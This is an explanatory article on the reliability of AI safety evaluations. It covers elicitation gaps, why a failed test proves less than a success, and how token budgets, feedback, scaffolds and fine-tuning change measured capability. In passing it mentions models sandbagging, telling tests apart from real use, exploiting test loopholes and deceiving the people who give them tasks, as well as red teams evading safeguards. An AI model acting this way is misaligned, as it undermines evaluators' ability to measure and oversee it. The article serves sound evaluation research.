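# How Evaluation Design and Testing Effort Affect the Reliability of AI Safety Assessments

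## What a safety assessment claims and what a test result can show

An AI safety assessment is a judgement about whether an artificial intelligence model has abilities that could cause serious harm, whether it tends to behave harmfully, and whether the protections around it hold. The models are general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers assess their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and private testing organisations assess them too. They base their judgements mainly on evaluations, which are structured tests of the model. Companies and governments rely on the results when they decide about releases, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

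Safety assessments rely heavily on testing because developers train their models rather than program them, and often learn what a model can do only by trying it out. A test result depends on the model, but also on how hard the testers tried, which methods they used and how they built the test.

### Three kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In a typical cybersecurity example, testers hide a string of characters, the "flag", in a computer system and ask the model to break in and find it. Security professionals train on the same kind of exercise, called capture-the-flag.

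A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) includes a simple test item for risk aversion, in which the model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. Any model that can read the question can give any of the answers, so the choice does not measure skill. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a model that keeps picking the certain $10 is to that extent risk-averse. Safety testers look at more worrying choices, such as whether a model deceives the person who gave it a task.

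A safeguard evaluation tests whether protections against misuse, such as filters and trained refusals, withstand deliberate attempts to evade them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a set-up in which specialists write harmful requests and a red team (people who play the attacker) tries to get the model to fulfil them. This produces a curve for each attacker showing how much effort it took to evade the safeguards.

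These evaluations support different arguments for safety. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inability (the model cannot do X, even without safeguards) from control (it cannot do X with the safeguards in place) and trustworthiness (it could do X but consistently will not). Evidence for one of these arguments is poor evidence for another. If a model knows hazardous facts but refuses to share them, its knowledge score alone overstates the risk. A refusal score alone can understate the risk, because a model that refuses most harmful requests may still give usable help on the few it answers. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore keeps such scores separate.

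The inability argument is the simplest of these arguments and the one that depends most on testing effort. A developer who makes it claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability, which is a rule-out claim.

### One assessment from start to finish

Goemans and colleagues work through a rule-out claim for cyber attacks. They start with a threat model, which describes who might use the AI model to do what harm to whom. In their main example, a technical non-expert looks for and exploits weaknesses in the software of critical national infrastructure. The concern is uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with the model's help than without it. The developer also needs a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its own policy or the law requires stronger protections. In this example, the model would reach the threshold if it raised the non-expert to the level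 of a cybersecurity apprentice.

At this stage, assessors can fail to list a threat. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, and new kinds of attack have no history to learn from. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) adds that an AI system acting on its own might find routes to harm that people overlook.

Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises on which performance should track the ability they fear. The cyber example has two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them, each with a pass mark. To set the pass marks, testers have to know how non-experts and apprentices score without the model. The volunteers who provide these scores may be less determined than real criminals, which would make the pass marks wrong. The tasks may also leave out a skill that matters.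 *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) says that either the tests must cover every relevant capability, or the testers must have grounds for confidence that low scores on the existing tests predict low scores on the missing ones. A developer eager to release the model also has a reason to pick tasks that the model fails.

The next step is elicitation, the work of getting the model to show its full ability. Testers revise their prompts, fine-tune the model (train it further on worked examples) and find ways around its refusals. They also build a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort for an unsophisticated attacker, but for the most capable they want testers to keep improving the set-up on practice tasks until the avoidable failures are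 gone and further work brings little improvement. Testers may stop too early, or lack something the attacker has, such as a state's private collection of software vulnerabilities to train on. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

The model then attempts the tasks, often several times each because its output varies. Every attempt has a limit, commonly a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and produce. Tokens are words or pieces of words. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts the input, the output and the model's intermediate reasoning. Other testers limit the number of turns or the time, which makes results hard to compare. Any of these limits can cut off an attempt that would have succeeded, and a larger budget can change the score. If a tool crashes, the attempt also counts as a failure of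 the model unless somebody reads the transcript.

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. Open-ended answers need a human expert or an autograder, which is a second model that marks answers against a rubric. Either grader can pass a bad answer or fail a good one. Testers sometimes convert success rates into a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

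The model scored below the pass mark on both sets of challenges. From this, the testers infer that it cannot do such tasks, then that it cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice, and finally that it poses no unacceptable risk by this route. Each of these inferences needs its own support. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template because arguments of this kind had largely stayed implicit, which makes their steps hard to check.

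Finally, someone decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Evaluations cannot run constantly, so a model may cross a threshold between rounds. Developers therefore set a safety buffer so that evaluations give a warning before the model reaches the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this buffer as a margin in months or computing power. Developers may still ignore the warning because pulling a model from the market is expensive.

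### Why a failure proves less than a success

If the model finds the flag, it can do the task under those conditions, barring cheating or a grading error. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the prompt may also have been poor, the tool broken or the budget too small, and the score would be the same. A hundred more failures in the same set-up would make the testers surer about that set-up, but they would still learn little about what the model could do with a better scaffold. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers can easily prove a dangerous ability by demonstrating it, but that its absence is harder to show because the model might not reveal what it can do.

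Some notation makes the point exact. Let p(e) be the model's success rate on the tasks when testers put in effort e, which covers prompts, tools, fine-tuning and budget. Let p\* be its success rate under the best elicitation that anyone in the threat model could manage. If those people could do at least what the testers did, then

p\* ≥ p(e).

Apart from chance variation between attempts, the test score is therefore a lower bound on the ability that matters. The difference, p\* − p(e), is the elicitation gap. Now let T be the capability threshold, expressed on the same scale. To rule out the danger a developer needs p\* < T, but the test has shown only that p(e) < T. The conclusion follows only with an extra premise:

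p\* − p(e) < T − p(e).

The elicitation gap has to be smaller than the distance from the score to the threshold. If the threshold is a success rate of 50% and the model scored 20%, the developer needs a reason beyond the score itself to think that better elicitation would add less than 30 percentage points. If it would add 40, the test has produced a false negative, a result that misses a danger the model poses.

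The premise is that the testers tried hard enough that nobody in the threat model could get the model to reach the threshold by trying harder or differently. Barnett and Thiergart list adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind a rule-out claim. Their list also includes that the evaluations cover every threat and that any dangerous model would pass the proxy tasks.

The premise is easier to defend for misuse than for harm a model might do on its own. For misuse, testers only have to do better than the attackers, and a developer can give them an advantage by providing a version of the model without safety training and letting them fine-tune it, while the public gets a monitored interface. This advantage shrinks if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, or if somebody steals them. For harm a model might do on its own, there are no attackers to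 outdo, so testers have to come close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the claim that they have. The criteria for reviewing developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cover the misuse case, including whether a developer justifies the claim that its elicitation matches the efforts of potential threat actors.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that developers handle this uncertainty by treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. Goemans and colleagues also recommend cautious thresholds. This is sensible, but a margin protects only if it is wider than the elicitation gap, and testers have to estimate that gap from something other than the score.

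For safeguards, a test instead gives an upper limit on protection. If a red team needs forty hours to get past the filters, the fastest attack takes at most forty hours, and a more skilled team might need only two. Propensity evaluations fit this pattern less well. One act of deception in a test shows that the model can deceive, though a model that never deceives in testing may still do so later. But testers usually want to know how often the model would deceive in ordinary use, and the rate in a contrived scenario can be higher or lower than that.

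### When a test overstates the danger

The lower-bound argument assumes that recorded successes are real, which is not always true. If the test questions were in the model's training data, a problem known as data contamination, a high score may reflect memory. Bengio and colleagues write that most developers neither track nor disclose this. Testers can cause a similar problem by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later score. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, avoids this by keeping practice tasks and test tasks separate, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Faulty grading can also produce false successes. An autograder may accept wrong answers, a multiple-choice format may let the model reach the right option by a shortcut, and a model may find a loophole that passes the check without doing the work.

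Some tests use easy proxies, which are tasks much simpler than causing the harm itself, so a model can complete the task without being able to cause the harm. For example, a model that answers questions about biology cannot necessarily help an amateur build a weapon. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the researcher Luca Righetti concludes that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is likely to be safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

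Righetti's reading is compatible with the asymmetry, even though it sounds like the reverse, because the two concern different steps of the inference. A success is stronger evidence than a failure about whether the model can do the task. But when the question is whether a model with known abilities is dangerous, the stronger evidence is that it cannot do something both easy and necessary for the harm. Righetti's reading still needs the premise about effort, since a failed quiz is reassuring only if the testers gave the model a proper chance at it.

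### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if repeating it would give the same result, and valid if the result bears on the danger being assessed. A scaffold with a broken file reader may produce a score near zero on every run, which is reliable but worthless as evidence about the model. An afternoon of probing by three expert hackers may test the danger directly, yet three other hackers might get a different result. Bengio and colleagues report this concern about red-teaming, where the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change the outcome. Repeating a test shows how much its results vary, and averaging helps with that variation, but neither corrects a test that measures the wrong thing.

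*Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, divides validity further into three kinds. Internal validity means the result reflects the model's ability and not a quirk of the test; the broken file reader and the leaked answers both destroy it. External validity means the result carries over to real use. Construct validity means the test measures the abstract quality it is supposed to measure, such as a tendency to deceive. The statement finds that existing benchmarks and audits are often weak on all three.

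### The evaluation gap

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the nearest thing to an official view, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. The results can err in either direction. Laboratory tests often overestimate a system's practical usefulness, but scores also depend heavily on the particular examples and prompts used. This makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous, and finding no risk does not show that the risk is low. Bengio and colleagues add that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Tegmark and colleagues had already written that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given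 harmful capability or behaviour".

In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers could no longer argue that those models were unable to give such help, so they had to base the case for release on the safeguards.

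## How the compute allowed per attempt changes the result

The compute allowed per attempt is the easiest part of testing effort to change, because testers only have to raise the token budget and let the model keep working. Until late 2025, this seldom made much difference on cyber tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models lost track of their work or failed to recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly made failed attempts longer. Models released since November 2025 can make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow.

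A score describes a model's performance at a particular compute budget. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a measured success rate as a property of the whole set-up, including the tasks, the scaffold and the budget.

### Measuring success as the budget grows

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which Jessica McFadyen and colleagues at AISI published in June 2026, measures the effect of the budget across 12 models and seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In the main experiment, the researchers ran three successive Claude Opus models from Anthropic and three successive GPT-5 models from OpenAI on five benchmarks:

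- TerminalBench, which consists of jobs at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software
- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines
- HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a grader marks against doctors' rubrics.

The study also reused AISI's earlier results on two cyber benchmarks. Ten models had attempted a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

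Every model in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. The researchers then loosened three limits. They raised the token budget to between 5 and 30 million per attempt, depending on the benchmark. The cyber tests had allowed 50 or 100 million. They added context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long attempt with a summary so the model can continue past the amount of text it can hold at once. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

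Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts, the researchers told it after every submission whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other five, they told it only that its answer had been saved.

From these attempts, McFadyen and colleagues drew cumulative success curves. For attempt i, let sᵢ be its final score, which on most benchmarks is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The curve at budget t is then the average over all N attempts:

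S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

The term 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if the success came within t tokens and 0 if it came later. Suppose a model succeeds after 200,000 tokens in one attempt, after 4 million in another, and never in a third. The curve is at zero up to 200,000 tokens, at one third from there to 4 million, and at two thirds afterwards. A tester who stopped every attempt at 1 million tokens would report a success rate of 33%.

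If the curve is still rising at the cap, the test ended too early to find the model's limit. The researchers measure this with a growth rate:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, gives g, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 46% at 10 million, g is 6 / 0.301, or about 20 percentage points.

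The growth rate affects whether a test can rule out a capability. If the capability threshold is a 50% success rate, this model falls below it at 46%. But at 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the model would gain the missing 4 points by about 16 million tokens, so an attacker who can pay for 60% more compute than the testers used could push it over the threshold. This assumes that the curve keeps rising at the same rate, which the formula cannot guarantee.

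McFadyen and colleagues treat a growth rate below 1 point per tenfold increase in the budget as weak. This is a strict standard for a plateau, because each model made 355 attempts at the capture-the-flag tasks and two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to exceed it. All ten models exceeded it on these tasks, as did all six on TerminalBench. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have got stuck early. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

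### How much the score rises

For each of the five main benchmarks, the researchers compared the score at their compute cap with the score at the budget other testers usually allow. Where usual budgets vary, they measured the gain from the highest of them.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
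| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains of about 12 points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied between models by roughly 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The usual budgets are also uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate them for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro from time and turn limits, and 42 of the 61 published sources they checked stated no token limit.

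AISI's July 2026 summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports larger gains than the table because it starts from a smaller token budget. It gives a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points, starting from 7.3 million or 16 million tokens, by which point the models have already made most of the gain.

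The summary's percentages are probably also relative to the starting score, though AISI does not specify this. The summary gives a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, which is close to the paper's 23% relative gain on FrontierMath, where the average score rose 11.7 points from its level at 1 million tokens to 62.5%. If so, a 25% gain on the software tasks would be about 13 points. Someone testing software skills would miss a lot with 1 million tokens but little with 16 million.

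The increase from 7.3 to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench is also small. Scores rose 1.3 points over that range, which corresponds to about 9 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the researchers still count TerminalBench among the benchmarks where scores keep growing. The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro gives about 1 point.

The late gains are clearer on cyber tasks, which matter most for safety assessments. For the March 2026 work, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, each ran some of their private cyber tasks with unusually large budgets of 50 million tokens and 1,000 turns, respectively. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

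AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, or about 5 points more per doubling. An increase from 5% to 30% could move a model across a capability threshold.

A single run remained affordable. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular paid under $1 for easy challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few. Testers pay more than an attacker would because they must run many tasks several times each, while an attacker may need only one success. AISI notes that its samples were large enough to show the effect of the budget but too small to determine the true success rates, and that it could not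 fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI's July research compared how long tasks take people with how many tokens models need for them. It covered 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks. For each task, the researchers took the cheapest successful run by any model, so that wasteful runs would not distort the comparison. The number of tokens grew with human working time as a power law:

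tokens ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0.

When a task takes a person ten times as long, a model needs ten times as many tokens if the exponent b is 1, and about five times as many if b is 0.7. Under a fixed budget, short tasks therefore get a full attempt while long ones run out of tokens, so failures are concentrated among the hardest tasks. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

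AISI illustrates the relationship with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These round numbers grow faster than the stated exponents allow, since even b = 1 means an hour-long task needs only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. They are best read as a loose guide until AISI publishes the full analysis.

The pattern in mathematics is similar but weaker. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the tokens GPT-5.4 used per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers, on problems the model solved at least half the time. The exponent relating the two was about 0.64. As in AISI's data, problems too hard for the model are excluded, so we can't tell from either result how many tokens an unsolved task would need, or whether any number would be enough.

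Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why a larger compute budget raises a score. The first is that larger tasks take more work, for a model as for a person, and in that case the model's cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost. The second is that extra compute can raise the success rate on tasks of the same size, though these gains level off. A low cap on compute hides both effects. The first is more worrying for risk assessment, because an attacker who would otherwise have to pay a skilled person has an obvious reason to pay for the compute instead.

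The token limit also changes estimates of time horizons. When AISI estimated time horizons for cyber tasks in May 2026, it kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens because without it the latest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. It acknowledged that the limit understated what the models could do. In July it estimated horizons for an 80% success rate at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. With the higher limit, the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and the horizon for one other recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

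These increases are large, but smaller than they would be if tokens were the only obstacle. With b = 1, twenty times the budget would be enough for tasks twenty times as long, but the horizons grew only six- or sevenfold. The models evidently fail some long tasks for other reasons. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, because AISI's longer estimates in May depended on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

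The measured speed of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the corresponding doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. (AISI's earlier figure of 4.7 months covers models since late 2024, a longer period with slower progress.) A developer that retests its models every three months and assumes a doubling time of 80 days would expect the horizon to roughly double between tests. If the doubling time for a well-funded attacker is actually 45 days, the horizon would quadruple, and a safety buffer based on the low-budget trend would be too small.

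The steeper trend appears because newer models gain more from extra tokens, at least on cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found the same on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but little sign of it on the other three benchmarks. Newer generations improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently; reductions in token use were less regular. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives some reason for caution about generalising. In its data, performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period, and the gain per token showed no consistent trend over time. It also found that the largest useful token budget has grown, which is enough to make an old cap misleading for a new model.

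### One long attempt or several short ones

Testers can use a compute budget in series, on one long attempt in which the model explores, checks its work and corrects mistakes. They can also use it in parallel, on several shorter attempts that each start from scratch, and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by either giving the whole budget to one attempt or splitting the same amount equally among ten.

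At the cap, splitting the tokens across several attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, and on HealthBench from 50% to 78%. It added 6 points on TerminalBench and only 3 each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. The gains differ because some tasks need more work than others before an attempt can succeed. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts did better than one once the total reached about 219,000 tokens, or 22,000 per attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro, the total had to exceed 23 million tokens. With fewer, each attempt ended before the model had made enough progress on the repair.

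The HealthBench result is less reliable than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grading model's random errors cancel out because they fall equally in both directions. But the researchers took the best of ten attempts, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one that the errors raised.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the compute budget into shorter attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with ten short attempts than with a single long attempt. A tester who runs many short attempts on a new model may therefore use a large total budget and still miss what the model can do in a single long attempt.

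Longer runs can bring diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows four agent systems (models that act through tools over many steps) from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rates their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Making independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten times as many attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating the best of the smaller set. Several systems beat that rate at small budgets by building on their earlier work. At larger budgets their solutions kept improving, but each further tenfold increase added less.

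### Whether feedback inflates the scores

One could object that these experiments reward persistence more than ability. A model that is allowed to submit 999 answers, and learns each time whether it was right, can keep guessing until it succeeds, which few real tasks allow.

On FrontierMath, the larger budget added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without, so feedback hardly affected the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so nearly half of the 15.5-point gain depended on telling the model when it was wrong.

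Even without feedback, though, the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. Someone using the model might not know which answer to keep, so McFadyen and colleagues rescored these attempts by the first submission alone and by the last submission alone. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The paper reports no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct answer once they had it. That can be true only of scoring by the last submission, because later submissions there added 12.7 points over the first.

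The findings about serial and parallel compute were the same under every scoring rule. In a small pilot, a model that picked the best submission also recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks. The objection is therefore right about how high the scores are, but it does not explain why they rise with the budget.

Whether to use the higher score, with feedback, or the lower score, without it, depends on the threat. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked, and a programmer can run the code, so feedback is realistic for them. This matters because AISI collected its cyber results only with feedback. Somebody following a model's advice on an open scientific question usually has no such signal, so the score without feedback, or even the score of the first answer, is closer to how well the model would perform for them.

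Repeated submissions also give a lenient grader more chances to pass a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, two stronger models rechecked a sample of the grading. The original grader had passed one of the 2,186 submissions that both models judged wrong.

### Where a larger budget barely helps

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government bodies from several countries jointly tested two unnamed open models, E and F, on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Cybench has 40 professional-level challenges, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. To see how the token limit affected the results, the participants allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then 5 million.

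Model E hit the 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the budget barely changed its success rate. The transcripts suggest that the extra tokens did not help because Model E sometimes got stuck repeating itself. In 29% of its runs, it made the same tool call with the same inputs at least three times in a row. Model F more often gave up early, and hit the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts. Both models made nearly all their gains before 1 million tokens.

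The slope of the success curve near the token cap is therefore a better guide to whether the budget was too small than how often a model runs out of tokens. For Model E, the curve was almost flat there. METR (2026) similarly argues, in a note on measuring model ability, that a raw score is adequate where extra spending hardly changes it, but that the measure has to take spending into account where returns to spending are high. Seah and colleagues report only one doubling, so their exercise does not show what would happen at larger budgets. A test that stopped at 5 million tokens would have missed the tasks that AISI's models solved after 10 million.

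A curve can also flatten because models stop before they use up their budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of the attempts without feedback ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and the other 8% used up the budget. On HealthBench, all the attempts without feedback ended in repeated answers. The small gains on these benchmarks show that the models ran out of new answers under this procedure. A different scaffold might have kept them searching. On HealthBench, ten fresh attempts did far better than one long one.

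The kind of task matters as well, even within cybersecurity. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared attack with defence in *Beyond Success Rate*. They tested attack on 39 Cybench challenges and defence on BOTS v1, a public exercise in which the model searches a company's security logs and answers 31 questions about two incidents. They limited most runs to $2.10 per task, then recalculated the scores as if they had stopped each run at $0.80.

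On the attack tasks, spending above $0.80 per attempt added 19 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10 for DeepSeek v4 Flash. On the defence tasks, it added 3 points for Claude and none for DeepSeek. A separate DeepSeek run with a $4.20 limit scored 73.9% on defence, compared with 73.0% at $2.10. According to the researchers, extra money gives a model more chances to explore and recover from a false start during an attack, but in an investigation the model often spends it on more searches after it has already overlooked the important piece of evidence.

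GPT-5.5, by contrast, gained more on defence (7 points) than on attack (3 points), where it already solved 91% of the challenges for under $0.80. The defence runs also had a limit of 250 messages. DeepSeek reached it in 14 of 93 attempts at the higher budget, up from 8 at the lower one, so some of the extra money may have gone unused.

Some of the models had probably also seen the defence exercise before. Given only the questions, without logs or tools, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%. A model that remembers an answer doesn't need a larger budget to find it, so the curves may be flat partly because the exercise is old enough for some models to have seen it. Kassianik and colleagues therefore do not treat the scores as a clean measure of investigative skill.

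Refusals can completely hide the effect of the token budget. Claude Fable 5 declined all 117 of its attempts at the attack tasks before making any tool calls, so it would have scored zero with any budget.

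## How prompts, tools and fine-tuning change the result

Two teams can test the same model on the same tasks with the same token budget and still report different scores because one team wrote better prompts, supplied better tools or fine-tuned the model. Prompting costs the least and requires only a chatbot account, while fine-tuning costs the most and requires access to the model's weights or to a training service.

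### The methods in order of effort

Testers usually start with the prompt. If they ask the model to work step by step, it writes out intermediate results before it answers. If they show it a few solved examples, it tends to copy the form and approach of those examples. Rewording a request may get past a refusal. Any user can do this without training the model, although longer prompts and answers use more tokens.

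Tools let the model act outside the conversation and check the results. With a Python interpreter it can calculate a result it would otherwise have to guess, and with a command line it can run an attack, read the error message and try again. Programmers can connect these tools to a model themselves, and other users get them ready-made in coding agents. According to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade association techUK, the institute found that better access to tools consistently improved results on its cyber tests.

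In best-of-n selection, the model produces several candidates and a person or program picks one. This makes bad answers matter less without improving any single answer, provided that whoever picks can recognise a good one. A hacker can try each exploit, but a novice with eight versions of a laboratory protocol may not know which of them works.

A scaffold controls what input the model gets at each step and what happens to its output. In ReAct, a common simple design, the model takes an action, gets the result and repeats. More elaborate designs use separate copies of the model to plan, act and judge, so that one copy can catch another's mistakes. Good scaffolds take skilled work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research. But once somebody publishes a scaffold, people who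 couldn't have written it can download it.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Testers can train it on worked examples, or let it attempt tasks and reward the successes (reinforcement learning). A small amount of training may stop a model from refusing, or from giving up with most of its budget unused. The developer can fine-tune a model, and so can anyone who downloads published weights or steals private ones. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service but limit the kind of training customers can do.

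### How much the methods add

METR measured the effect of several of these methods together in 2024. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks in programming, system administration, research and question answering, and ran increasingly capable agents on them. With the same simple scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before any training to follow instructions, and the version released in June 2023 completed 30%. This gain from OpenAI's post-training (the training that follows the initial, most expensive stage) was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

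METR then tried to raise the model's success rate by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and having the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best of the eight. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but with a margin of error of 6 points on each figure, the increase was not statistically significant.

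METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once the developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% figure is probably too low. It also left out some tasks on which an earlier agent had never succeeded, which can exaggerate the differences between agents. On the other hand, METR may have missed possible improvements, because it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted service and did not train the model on human demonstrations. Few of the tasks resembled the dangerous ones that a safety assessment is about.

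A survey from the previous year suggests much larger gains. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results for many such methods and converted them into a common unit. Let C be the compute a developer used to train a model, and C′ the compute it would need to train an equally good model without the method. The compute-equivalent gain is then

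C′ / C.

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools improved Toolformer's results at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use, compared with before |
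|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 on knowledge, mathematics and date questions | unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | more than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | more than 10 on a programming test | about 80 times |
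| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | more than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | unchanged |

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives the benefit as equivalent to between five and twenty times more training compute, a range that seems to come from this survey. However, Davidson and colleagues found that most methods gained more than 5 and some more than 20, and many of their figures are lower bounds. The figures are also rough, since the researchers ran no experiments of their own, and often apply only to certain tasks. For example, a calculator that improves a model's arithmetic as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute may not improve its essays at all.

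The survey and METR's experiment conflict less than they appear to. Fine-tuning to follow instructions produced the largest gain in the survey, and similar training also contributed to GPT-4's rise from 5% to 30% in METR's experiment. Developers have usually made this gain before outside testers get a model, so testers need to know how much more the model could improve.

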